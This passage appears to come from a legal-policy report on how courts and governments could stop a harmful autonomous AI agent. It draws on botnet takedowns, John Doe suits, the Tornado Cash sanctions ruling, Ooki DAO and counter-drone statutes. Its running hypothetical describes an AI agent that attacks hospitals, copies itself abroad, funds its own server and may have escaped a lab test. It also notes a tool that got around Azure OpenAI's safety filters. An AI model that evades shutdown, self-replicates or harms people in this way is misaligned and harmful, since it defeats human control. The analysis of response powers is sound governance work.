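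Hackers working for China stole files with malware called PlugX. One version always contacted the same server, which a French law enforcement agency had gained access to, and the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. When an infected computer made contact, the server requested its internet address and, if the computer was in the United States, sent the command. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* explains that the FBI kept applying for warrants because each one lasted 14 days and it had not yet reached every infected computer.

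| Operation | Threat known by | First warrant sought or issued | Announced | US machines cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange web shells | 2 March 2021 | 9 April 2021 | 13 April 2021 | Hundreds |
| KV botnet | 24 May 2023 | 6 December 2023 | 31 January 2024 | Hundreds |
| PlugX | 2012 | 28 August 2024 | 14 January 2025 | About 4,258 |

Most of the delay came before the FBI went to a judge, while it identified machines and tested its commands. The web shell warrant came 38 days after Microsoft released its fixes, and the KV warrant came more than six months after governments first warned publicly about the hackers. The court stage was faster. The KV agent swore the affidavit by telephone, and the web shell operation was public four days after the FBI applied for its warrant. An investigator who has to write and test a safe delete command for unfamiliar software will probably need weeks,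 even if a judge signs quickly.

The FBI has kept using the approach in 2026. In April the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, in which the FBI reset routers in more than 23 states. Russian military intelligence had been using the routers to intercept passwords. In November the department announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that investigators had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites. Criminals had used Gootloader in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, at a cost of about $28.8 million.

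### Private suits against John Does

A company cannot ask for a search warrant, but it can sue unidentified defendants. In February 2010, a year before Coreflood, Microsoft sued 27 John Does over the Waledac botnet, and a federal court in Virginia ordered 277 domain names offline before the defendants heard about the case. In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York granted Google a preliminary injunction against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. The court found that Google was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

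Microsoft used the same technique to protect an AI service. In December 2024 it sued ten John Does, alleging that they had stolen customers' access keys to its Azure OpenAI Service and built a tool to get around the safety filters on image generation. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme. By February 2025 Microsoft had identified some of the defendants, partly because the seizure gave it evidence and led members of the group to blame one another. It amended its complaint to name four, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Because Microsoft was protecting its own service, it could cancel the stolen keys without a court order, but it needed one for the part of the operation that ran on other companies' systems.

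Under the federal rules, a plaintiff who wants a restraining order without notice must swear to specific facts showing immediate and irreparable injury, and its lawyer must explain why the other side should not be notified first. The order expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. In Coreflood, the court scheduled its hearing for 25 April, 13 days after the restraining order.

An order against people who will ignore it matters mostly for its effect on others. In 2015 record companies sued the anonymous operators of a copycat music site, and the restraining order also covered registrars and other firms that served the site and knew about the order. Cloudflare, which helped deliver the site to visitors, objected. According to the University of Akron's *CloudFlare Enjoined From Aiding Infringers* (2015), the court held that an internet provider that keeps connecting users to such a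 site after learning of the order can be aiding and abetting the violation. A hospital with an order against a John Doe could show it to the company hosting the server, which would then risk contempt of court if it kept the server running.

### "Persons unknown" in England

English courts allow claims against "persons unknown", but they worry more openly about whether the defendant can find out. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), a woman injured by a hit-and-run driver wanted to sue the unidentified driver so that the car's insurer would have to pay. The Supreme Court did not allow it. It distinguished unnamed defendants who can be described well enough to reach, such as squatters in a particular building, from those whom nobody can locate or contact. The court said a claim cannot normally go ahead without some way of bringing it to the defendant's attention.

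Under that distinction, a hacker who answers email can be sued. In the *CMOC* litigation, which began in 2017, an English judge imposed a worldwide freeze on the assets of unidentified email fraudsters and allowed the victim to serve papers by means including Facebook Messenger. In the case of the agent attacking the hospitals, the email address on the rented account might be enough for service. If the renter has died or the address was never real, *Cameron* is a serious obstacle, and serving a group that has no legal form raises separate problems.

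In *Wolverhampton City Council v London Gypsies and Travellers* (2023), councils wanted injunctions against people who might set up unauthorised camps in future and who could not be identified when the court made the order. The UK Supreme Court held that judges can grant such orders, even without notice, if there is a compelling need and strict safeguards. These include limits on time and area, advertising the application where possible, full disclosure of points against it, and a generous right for anyone affected to ask the court to cancel the order. A claimant might use this reasoning to seek an order against whoever runs the next copy of a harmful agent. However, the case was about land, and an agent that moves between servers has no obvious equivalent of a geographical limit.

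### Nobody on the other side

Judges also hear only one side when they issue ordinary search warrants, but in a normal investigation the police then charge someone, whose lawyer can challenge the warrant. Botnet operators are often abroad, and those who stay anonymous never appear in court. An innocent owner whose router works as before has little reason to sue. The FBI's view that changing a router's settings is a way of seizing it has therefore faced little challenge from anyone with an interest in proving it wrong.

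Delayed notice makes this worse. The judge in the KV case had to decide whether the government could wait up to 60 days after the search to notify owners. In PlugX, the FBI asked to postpone notice under the ninth warrant until 11 January 2025. If the earlier warrants had the same date, someone whose computer the FBI cleaned on the first day would have waited more than four months. The FBI wanted the delay because early publicity would have let the hackers change the malware before the FBI reached the remaining machines. But an owner whose computer stopped working properly in September would not have known that the government had sent it a command.

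The safeguards have mostly been technical. The FBI has tested commands before sending them, avoided reading owners' content and chosen changes that owners can undo. However, undoing a change can make a device vulnerable again. After an earlier operation against the Moobot botnet, the Justice Department warned that a router returned to factory settings would be open to reinfection unless its owner also changed the default password.

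### Computers abroad

American judges have limited the commands to computers in the United States. The Coreflood order covered only American computers, and Estonian authorities seized additional servers in Estonia at the US government's request. In the PlugX case, the French agency already had access to the server regardless of where the infected machines were, but the American warrant covered only machines in the United States.

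When someone has hidden a computer's location, investigators using a Rule 41(b)(6) warrant may discover only after getting in that the computer is in another country. An American warrant is no defence to a foreign computer crime charge, and would presumably not count as authority under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. The warrant effectively has no force abroad unless the government can get help from the local police or plead necessity in international law.

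### Attacks that end before the order

The record attack by one of the four botnets that investigators disrupted in March 2026 lasted 35 seconds. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) reports that most such attacks in 2025 took less than ten minutes. No court can act fast enough to interrupt an attack that short, but a seizure prevents the next one. That matters a lot with botnets like these four, which had already issued hundreds of thousands of attack commands.

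Worms are harder to stop because they copy themselves from computer to computer without waiting for an operator. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Responders had more time with Conficker, which appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, because it needed instructions from its operators to do much more than spread.

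Each computer infected with Conficker used the date to generate a list of 250 domain names a day and tried to contact them, so the operators needed to register only one and did not rely on a single command server. Researchers worked out the formula and began registering the names first. In February 2009 Microsoft, security firms, and the organisations that manage domain names announced a collaboration that became known as the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to a conviction.

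The operators responded with a version that, from 1 April, chose from 50,000 names a day spread over more than 100 national domains. The group had no power to order registries to block names, but most agreed when asked, including some in countries whose governments rarely cooperate with each other. This greatly reduced the operators' chances of reaching infected machines through domain names. It did not shut down the botnet, because infected computers could also pass updates directly to one another, and in April some received a new version that way.

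The volunteers also could not clean the machines. Because they had collected the domain names, infected computers called in to servers they ran, as Coreflood's victims later called in to the FBI's. In the United States, sending those computers a command to alter them without their owners' permission would have risked breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Conficker's designers had also made the worm accept only updates signed with the operators' secret cryptographic key. A court order like the one in the Coreflood case could have solved the legal problem, but the volunteers would still have lacked the key. Millions of computers remained infected long after the operators seemed to have lost interest.

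### The test case

Rule 41(b)(6) does not help the hospitals in the test case. Its first ground concerns hidden locations, but the server's location is known and only the renter's name is missing. Its second ground covers computers damaged without authorisation, which includes the hospitals' machines but not the server, because the renter deliberately put the agent there. The rule would apply if the server belonged to another victim and the agent had damaged machines in five districts.

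Investigators would instead ask for an ordinary warrant in the district where the server is, to seize it as a tool used in a crime. Not knowing who the operator is may even make the warrant easier to get, because a judge would readily infer criminal intent if an agent broke into hospitals from an account under a false name. The inference would be weaker if the police knew that the agent had escaped from a laboratory's test, like OpenAI's.

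A judge can approve a warrant by telephone, so authorities could conceivably act within an hour if an investigator and a prosecutor are already working on the case and the host can identify the machine. They would probably take longer. Even in Coreflood, where investigators had prepared everything in advance, the court issued its order the day after prosecutors filed the suit. The government may also lack grounds for a similar civil suit, because Coreflood relied on laws against fraud and interception, and an AI agent that breaks into hospital systems and corrupts records may be doing neither. The hospitals could sue a John Doe under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and show any order to the host, but they would probably need at least a day.

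Once the agent has copied itself abroad, the Americans would need a foreign partner, as they did in PlugX. Most of these operations were possible because botnet malware is built to obey remote commands, and investigators could send one that stopped it. But copies of an AI agent that make their own decisions may have no common server to replace and no command that reliably stops them. Cutting off one host would then leave the other copies running, a problem that Perez treats as characteristic of AI agents.

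The takeover variant needs none of these procedures, because a court can order both companies to leave the agent switched off. The PlugX deletion would be a bad model for that order, because nobody had a legitimate claim to PlugX, while the agent may be the most valuable thing the developer owns. The temporary stop used against Coreflood is a better model, provided that the host keeps a copy of the agent for whichever company wins.

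## Tornado Cash: software that nobody controls

The FBI could pause Coreflood because the program followed commands from whoever ran its server. The core programs of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, accept no such commands. Since 2020, nobody, including the developers, has been able to change them or switch them off. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 under an emergency power that covers only property, so the courts had to decide whether a program with no controller is property.

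### How a program loses its controller

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers keep and update together. Despite the name, it is not necessarily a legal contract. Tornado Cash runs on a blockchain called Ethereum, where anyone can run a smart contract by sending it a request and paying a small fee. No single company hosts the program, so shutting down one server would not stop it.

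Some smart contracts are mutable, meaning somebody can still change or disconnect them. An immutable contract has no key that would allow this. Developers can make a mutable contract immutable, but nobody can undo this.

Tornado Cash's developers, who included Roman Storm and two Russians, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, put their first contracts on Ethereum in 2019. The central ones, called pools, let a user pay in, say, 100 Ether (Ethereum's currency), receive a password, and later use it to withdraw 100 Ether to a different address. Anyone could link the two payments if only one person had paid in, but with thousands of depositors, an outsider can't tell whose money is coming out.

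At first the developers could update the pools. According to the Fifth Circuit's 2024 ruling on the sanctions, *Van Loon v. TREA*, more than 1,100 people took part in a "trusted setup ceremony" in 2020 that permanently removed this ability. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became immutable.

People still ran other parts of Tornado Cash. It had a website and a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions by voting through software. Holders of the TORN token could vote on new projects and optional features, but not on the pools.

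A blockchain's community can stop even an immutable contract by agreeing to change the network's rules, as most of the Ethereum community did in 2016 to undo a large theft. But that took the cooperation of many people in different countries, which no court could have ordered.

### The 2022 sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies once the President declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mainly from abroad. The President can then block (freeze) any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and forbid transactions in it. President Obama used the Act in 2015 against people responsible for serious cyberattacks and in 2016 against supporters of North Korea's weapons programmes. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides whom such orders cover and lists them by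 name.

On 8 August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, along with the service's website, 37 smart contracts and an address for donations. It did so because the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers already under sanctions, had laundered stolen cryptocurrency through the service. Three months later OFAC replaced the entry with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses. It treated Tornado Cash as an organisation and the contracts as that organisation's property, and did not claim that North Korea owned or ran the software.

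The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the pools, although people with money inside could ask OFAC for a licence to withdraw it. The pools kept running, and the North Korean hackers could still take their money out, but law-abiding users were stopped. One of the six people who sued the Treasury had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Others risked liability for unsolicited money, since anyone can send cryptocurrency to an address without the recipient's consent.

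### Why the pools were not property

A federal district court in Texas sided with the Treasury, ruling that Tornado Cash was an entity OFAC could sanction, that the smart contracts were its property, and that the DAO had an interest in them because it profited from the service. The six users appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On 26 November 2024, three judges unanimously reversed the decision.

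The Treasury needed to win on all three points, so it was enough for the judges to decide that the immutable contracts were not property. They interpreted "property" themselves instead of deferring to OFAC's definition. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*.

IEEPA does not define "property". Dictionaries from around 1977 describe it as something a person owns or could own, and the Supreme Court has called the right to exclude others one of the most essential parts of ownership. Nobody can exclude anyone from the pools, and the judges pointed out that even the sanctions had not kept the North Koreans from their money.

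The Treasury replied that OFAC's regulations define property very broadly, to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever". The judges noted that the other items on OFAC's list, such as cheques, ships and patents, are all things people can own, and they read the general phrases in the same way. They also rejected the Treasury's more specific arguments:

- The Treasury called the pools a standing offer that users accept by depositing money, and the district court compared them to a vending machine. The appeals judges answered that a contract needs two parties, and that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.
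- The Treasury called the pools a service. The judges considered them a tool that people use in providing a service, since the code involves no human effort.
- The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an owner profits from a patent. The judges found that the fees came from a separate, mutable contract, and saw no evidence that any foreigner had received them.

The right to exclude is a convincing test of ownership for the pools but a doubtful general rule. Someone who loses the only key to a safe still owns its contents, so losing control does not by itself end ownership. The pools differ because their developers deliberately gave up control and left them open to everyone.

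Under this reasoning, developers can also put a program beyond these sanctions by giving up the power to change it. The judges acknowledged that leaving "certain uncontrollable technology" outside OFAC's authority had real downsides, and said it was up to Congress to update the law.

The ruling is fairly narrow. It covers only the immutable contracts, and the judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash counts as an entity. Cryptocurrency in a pool is separate from the pool's code. Ether that the Lazarus Group deposited is presumably still property in which the group has an interest, since it holds the passwords. *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, points out that prosecutors can still charge people. American prosecutors have charged Storm and Semenov with money laundering and sanctions offences, and Dutch authorities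 arrested Pertsev, but the pools would keep running even if all three were convicted.

### The delisting and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling

The Treasury chose not to appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), and removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It left Semenov on the list, as the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* noted. The Treasury did not concede that it had lacked the power to impose the sanctions, and said that it had "exercised [its] discretion", according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025).

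The Treasury also argued that the removal left the district court with nothing to decide. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports that the users objected within days and insisted on a judgment. They had a practical reason, because an agency that voluntarily withdraws a sanction may later try to reimpose it.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the same provision of IEEPA, and six of the nine justices held that the Act does not let the President impose tariffs. The majority found that each of the nine verbs in the provision, such as "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", describes a distinct way of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans who trade with them. It refused to add a power that Congress had not listed. The decision did not depend on the meaning of "property".

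Three of the six also wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt from the principle that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates major powers. That part of the opinion lacked a majority, but the ruling as a whole supports the Fifth Circuit's close reading of the text. IEEPA's nine verbs do not include "disable" or "delete". A government lawyer would now probably hesitate to argue that the statute lets officials break into a computer and erase a program.

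IEEPA is more useful for putting pressure on a host. The President may "direct and compel" as well as prohibit, and an American company cannot keep renting a server to a customer whose property OFAC has blocked. In the test case, the renter's false name is the obstacle, because OFAC would need grounds to think that a foreigner has an interest in the server or the agent. The Act allows officials to block property while they investigate, which could help if the evidence points abroad but the renter is still unidentified. If the renter turned out to be an American acting alone, the block would lose its legal basis.

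### Ooki DAO: a group with keys but no address

Ooki DAO also ran software on Ethereum, but some of its members could still control it. A company called bZeroX had built a platform where people bet on cryptocurrency prices with partly borrowed money. The company held administrator keys that let it update the code, pause trading and move funds. In August 2021 it handed control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, alleged that bZeroX's founders expected this to put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

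The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. Unlike a John Doe suit, the case was against the group itself, which had no registered office and no officers to receive court papers. The CFTC put the papers in the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, accepted this as service the following month (The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022)).

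Four outside groups from the cryptocurrency industry asked the judge to reconsider. After it emerged that the CFTC knew the identities of two token holders, he required it to serve them too, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022). In December he ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which the CFTC could sue even though the DAO had never registered as a company. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum Chat Box* (2022) explains that California law allowed service in a manner reasonably likely to reach the defendant. The English courts applied much the same test in *Cameron*, and a chat box that members read probably meets it better than an inactive email address.

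Nobody appeared for the DAO. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Judge Orrick took the CFTC's allegations as true, as courts usually do when a defendant doesn't appear, and called the absence a "strategic decision". He fined the DAO $643,542 for three violations and permanently banned it from offering such trades in the United States. The industry groups had argued that voting tokens did not give their holders control of the platform. Orrick found that the holders controlled the keys, but no member of the DAO had challenged the evidence.

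The Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) ordered the DAO to take down its trading website and required any US web host or domain registrar with actual notice of the order to remove the pages. Judge Orrick wrote that shutting the website "may be the only way" to give the ban any effect.

The judgment did not directly order anyone to disable the smart contracts. Stopping the software depended on the cooperation of the DAO's members, who could have paused trading with their keys. The ban gave them a reason to do so, but an anonymous member who ignored it had little to fear. The order could cut off most ordinary customers, but anyone with enough technical skill could bypass the website and send requests straight to the contracts.

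Regulators could try the same approach with Tornado Cash's website, and perhaps with its mutable contracts, if a court accepted that some group ran them. It would not work on the pools, because no member of the group has a key that controls them.

### Suing the property instead of the owner

In civil forfeiture, the government sues property connected to a crime, not the property's owner, and can take ownership without convicting anyone. Under the general federal rules, it must show that the property was more likely than not connected to the crime. It has to send notice to people it knows may have a claim, but can notify everyone else by publishing on a government website. If no one comes forward within about two months, it can win by default. An innocent owner who comes forward can get the property back.

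These rules suit cases where the controller is unknown, and officers can often seize the property under a warrant at the start of the case. But forfeiture works better on money than on software, because copies of a program may be out of the court's reach. The civil statute clearly covers the proceeds of computer crime, while tools such as servers are easier to confiscate after a conviction.

Sometimes the owner no longer exists. Under the English doctrine of *bona vacantia* (Latin for "ownerless goods"), property that belongs to nobody passes to the Crown. The Companies Act 2006 applies this to whatever a company still owns when it is dissolved. The Crown can disclaim property it does not want. Former directors or shareholders can usually apply within six years to have the company restored, and the law then treats it as if it had never been dissolved.

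The American equivalent is called escheat, but it may not apply to a recently dissolved company. Many states let a dissolved corporation continue to exist while it settles its affairs. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, this period normally lasts three years.

An AI agent usually consists of several kinds of property. Its weights, the numbers that determine how its underlying model behaves, are stored as files that anyone with access can copy.

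| Part of the system | Civil forfeiture (US) | *Bona vacantia* (England) |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Possible, but an innocent host can claim it back | Only if the dissolved company owned it |
| Weights | The copy on a seized disk, not copies elsewhere | The company's copy and any intellectual property rights |
| Cloud and email accounts | Rarely worth it, since the provider can close them | The company's contract rights, if the contract survives |
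| Funds | Yes, if linked to a crime and within reach | Yes, but spending cryptocurrency requires the key |

The law on weights is the least settled. It is unclear whether copyright protects them. If the developer has published them, taking one copy achieves very little. Many agents run on another company's model, so the dissolved owner never had any rights in the weights.

### An agent whose owner no longer exists

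Suppose the renter in the test case was an English company that dissolved last month, and its agent is still attacking hospitals and paying for its server from a cryptocurrency wallet. The company's rights in the agent now belong to the Crown, which may not know the agent exists. The Crown could presumably consent to shutting it down, as the company could have. But officials would first have to work out what the company owned, which would take far longer than an hour. They might also prefer to disclaim the agent, in case owning it made the Crown responsible for the attacks.

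If the company was registered in Delaware, its former directors could probably still consent on its behalf, or a court could appoint a receiver to do so. A host could act on that consent even if the directors had lost every password. Finding a former director by telephone is probably the fastest option, though an emergency warrant to seize the server might come sooner.

If the only key to the agent's wallet is stored on the server, deleting the agent could destroy the funds that Leibo and colleagues propose a court should seize, and with them the hospitals' compensation. Investigators would therefore need to copy the disk first. The copy would also protect the host if the former directors restored the company and demanded its property back.

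*Van Loon* is unlikely to prevent the government from intervening. Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, the agent runs on a machine that the host can disconnect, so it is closer to a vending machine that its owner can unplug. The ruling would matter more if an agent ran on a decentralised network with no host. The government might then be unable to treat the program as property, although it could still pursue the money and any website or account through which people used it.

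## Drones: power to act before finding the pilot

Since 2018, a law Congress wrote specifically for drones has let certain American officials jam, take over or shoot down a drone without knowing who is flying it. The law also exempts them from the criminal statutes they would otherwise break by doing so. By contrast, the Treasury tried to stop Tornado Cash with a 1977 law that covers only property.

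The law is section 124n of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. In American law, an unmanned aircraft is one that nobody on board can fly. An unmanned aircraft system also includes the equipment that controls the aircraft remotely.

### What the 2018 law allowed

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General can authorise staff in their departments to use this power. Before Congress widened the law in December 2025, it covered only staff whose duties included protecting people, facilities or assets (U.S. Code, 2023).

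They could protect only a "covered facility or asset", meaning a place in the United States that one of the two departments had identified as high-risk and a potential target for unlawful drones. The place also had to relate to a listed federal job, such as border security, Secret Service protection, federal courts and prisons, or major public events. A governor could ask for federal help at a mass gathering, but only for a set time and place.

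The drone had to pose a "credible threat" to the safety or security of the protected place. Congress left the two departments to define that phrase, in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation. If the threat existed, officials could do any of the following that was necessary to deal with it:

- detect, identify and track the drone, including by intercepting its control signals;
- warn the operator;
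- disrupt control of the drone, for example by jamming its radio link;
- take over the controls;
- confiscate the drone;
- use reasonable force to disable, damage or destroy it.

Officials did not need the operator's consent or a judge's approval in advance, and they did not have to identify the operator. Intercepting signals might reveal the pilot's location, but officials could bring the drone down first. The government could then keep it through forfeiture. All of these provisions remain in the current version.

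### Setting criminal laws aside in advance

Section 124n begins by listing criminal laws that do not bar the actions it authorizes. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that these laws had limited what police could do about drones, because almost every technique risked breaking at least one of them.

| Law set aside | What it normally restricts | How stopping a drone could break it |
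|---|---|---|
| Title 49, section 46502 | Seizing an aircraft (air piracy) | Taking over the controls |
| Title 18, section 32 | Damaging or destroying aircraft | Shooting the drone down |
| Title 18, section 1030 (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | Hacking and damaging computers | Breaking into the drone's control system |
| Title 18, section 1367 | Interfering with satellites | Jamming satellite navigation |
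| Title 18, chapter 119 (Wiretap Act) | Intercepting communications | Reading the control signals |
| Title 18, chapter 206 (Pen/Trap Statute) | Collecting data about communications | Tracing signals to the operator |

Because of the list, an official who acts within the power does not commit a crime under those laws. Knowing this beforehand makes it easier to act in the few seconds available. Without the list, an official who brought down a drone over a stadium might have to plead necessity at trial or hope that Congress would later pass an immunity law.

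The protection covers only actions that the power authorizes, so an official who shoots down a drone that poses no credible threat cannot rely on it. For drones, section 124n also gives officials the separate authority they need to use the law enforcement exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

A section of the same name elsewhere in the U.S. Code gives the Defense Department a similar power and sets aside the same laws. The Energy Department's version, *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, sets aside "any provision of title 18", the main federal criminal code.

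A short list is easier for Congress to think through, but it can leave out a law that matters. Section 124n's list, for example, omits the federal requirement to have a licence or other authorisation to transmit by radio. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, therefore concluded in *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) that police still need its authorisation before they transmit signals to stop a drone.

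The list also deals mainly with crimes and does not mention ordinary lawsuits over damaged property. The section creates no compensation scheme for owners if officials destroy a harmless drone, so an owner would have to use the general rules on suing the government.

### Safeguards and repeated expiry

Before designating a protected place, officials had to carry out a risk assessment covering possible effects on air traffic, interference with wireless communications, danger to people and property nearby, and the consequences of leaving a drone alone. They therefore weighed many of the risks before any drone appeared, though without a judge's involvement.

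The section's other safeguards still apply. Officials must coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when their actions might affect aviation safety. They may intercept a drone's communications only as far as necessary and must normally delete the records within 180 days, though they can keep them longer for reasons such as a prosecution, a lawsuit or a continuing security operation.

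Twice a year, the two departments must brief Congress jointly with the Department of Transportation. The briefings must describe the times when officials used the power, including any that may have harmed people or private property. They can help Congress spot a pattern of mistakes, but they don't help the owner of a particular drone.

Congress also set the power to expire, originally on 5 October 2022. It extended the power nine times between December 2022 and March 2025, once by only five weeks. Most of the extensions were part of spending bills, so Congress probably did not seriously review the power each time.

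According to the dates in the Code, three of those extensions became law one to five days late. The power expired again on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not set a new date until 18 December. Temporary legislation may have covered some of these gaps. An official who jammed a drone during a gap it did not cover was not exempt from the laws in the table. Expiry dates are a reasonable safeguard for an unusual power, but frequent short extensions make it harder for officials to know whether they may act.

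### Local police since December 2025

On 18 December 2025 Congress rewrote the section through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence act. Federal officials may now act when necessary "to enforce the law" or "protect the public", as well as to protect a designated place, so designation limits them much less than before. As worded, the credible-threat test applies only when they are protecting a designated place. The departments can also now authorise contractors. The federal power lasts until 30 September 2031.

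The Act also gave state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies their own power, which lasts until 31 December 2031. They may act against a drone that poses a credible threat to people, facilities, large events, critical infrastructure or prisons. Congress set aside state and local laws for them, as well as the federal laws in the table. Officers must train first, use approved technology and report any action against a drone within 48 hours. Anyone who knowingly acts without the required federal coordination faces a fine of up to $100,000 or suspension of the power.

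The SAFER SKIES Act did not define "credible threat". According to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority*, the departments adapted the standard that federal officials had used since 2018. Their rule, which begins with the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026. Under it, a threat is credible if a reasonable person in the counter-drone operator's position, with the same training and information, would conclude that the drone poses a risk they can explain. Relevant signs include flying in restricted airspace, carrying an unusual attachment or ignoring warnings. Past intrusions at the same place are not enough without a current sign that this particular drone is dangerous.

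The trained officer closest to the situation decides whether to act. A superior can order the officer to hold back, but cannot order action if the officer thinks the conditions are not met. The officer should warn the pilot first if time and equipment allow, and must use the least disruptive method that works. If stopping the drone would endanger the public more than the drone does, the officer must not intervene.

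Agencies must normally give notice at least 30 days before an operation that might disable drones, and submit a signed plan at least seven days before, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). The notice can be shorter when 30 days is not feasible. For a fixed site such as a prison or a power station, a plan can last up to a year. Once officers switch on equipment that can disable drones, they have about five minutes to notify air traffic control. Officers with only basic training may detect drones and warn pilots, but may not disable a drone even in an emergency.

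ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* cites more than 600 drone incursions at American World Cup venues by 20 June 2026. An incursion is not necessarily an attack, and some pilots may have been fans who didn't know the rules. The FBI's training centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July, according to the Congressional Research Service, so most local police could not yet use the new power in practice. It is harder to tell how often federal officials use their own power, because the section requires briefings to Congress but not a public count of the drones they bring down.

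The section gives private owners of protected places no power. A hospital's security guards cannot jam a drone over the roof, even if it looks dangerous. Congress has told the Attorney General to report on whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure and, if they cannot, to recommend ways to extend the power to the infrastructure's owners.

### The German ruling on hijacked aircraft

The German Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar power over aircraft with people on board. In January 2003 an armed man took control of a small plane and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. After that incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law in 2005 that let its armed forces shoot down an aircraft if they had to assume that someone would use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent this. They had to try warnings,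 diversion and warning shots first, and only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order.

Hijacked planes raise the same problem as hijacked computers, because the people entitled to control the machine have lost control to someone else. Six frequent flyers challenged the law. The court heard their case because it was unreasonable to expect them to wait until they were victims of a hijacking.

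The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* found that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and human dignity. The state would be deliberately killing passengers and crew, who could not escape or influence what happened, as a means of saving others. Lepsius, in a commentary in the *German Law Journal*, describes the central question as whether the state may weigh the lives in the plane against those in the target area, and the court held that it may not.

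The court also rejected the argument that passengers consent to the risk when they board, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction". It held that the passengers were protected even if they might die soon anyway, because a short remaining life has the same protection as a long one. It also rejected the argument that hijacked passengers become part of the weapon.

Uncertainty about what was happening on board strengthened the case against the law. A pilots' association told the court that fighter pilots can get only so close to a suspicious plane, and that the hijackers' intentions usually remain a guess until the end. An organisation of cabin crew added that messages from the cabin to the ground are unreliable and that the situation can change within seconds. In the Frankfurt case, it took about half an hour to establish that the hijacker was a confused man acting alone. He landed after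 the authorities arranged the telephone call he had demanded.

The court reached the opposite conclusion about aircraft carrying nobody or only the attackers, and considered it "immediately obvious" for unmanned aircraft. People suspected of an attack can prove the suspicion wrong by turning away or landing, so it is fair that they bear the risk of a mistake. The state must still consider people on the ground, because falling wreckage could kill them.

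Even so, the court struck down the whole provision, including the part about unmanned aircraft. It read the German constitution as barring the armed forces from using military weapons in this kind of emergency at home. It also held that the whole cabinet had to decide on any deployment affecting more than one state, and that the decision could not be left to one minister, even in urgent cases. In 2012 the court's two senates jointly allowed military weapons in disasters of exceptional scale, but confirmed the cabinet requirement, including for urgent cases.

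A power to act against drones is easy to justify in principle but difficult to give to the military. In October 2025, days after drone sightings closed Munich airport, the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police jam or shoot down drones. The police are not subject to the constitutional limits on the armed forces and do not need a cabinet meeting before each decision.

### What carries over to software

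The American drafting method would work for software. Congress has already exempted officials from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when they hack into drones, and it could do the same when they hack into rented servers. It could also easily require a credible threat, an attempt to warn the operator and the least disruptive effective method.

The limit on location would not carry over as well to AI agents. A drone has to come to the stadium or prison that officials are protecting, so a list of protected places also limits where they can use force. An AI agent can attack a hospital from anywhere. If Congress listed hospitals as protected places and let officials disable whatever was attacking them, they could intervene on servers anywhere in the country.

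Shooting down a drone usually ends the threat it poses, and officers can see that the drone is down. Responders who delete an agent from one server, however, may not know whether copies exist elsewhere. A statute for software would need to cover copies discovered later without allowing officials to search every computer that might hold one. It could sensibly require a current sign of danger from each machine, as the drone rule does for each drone.

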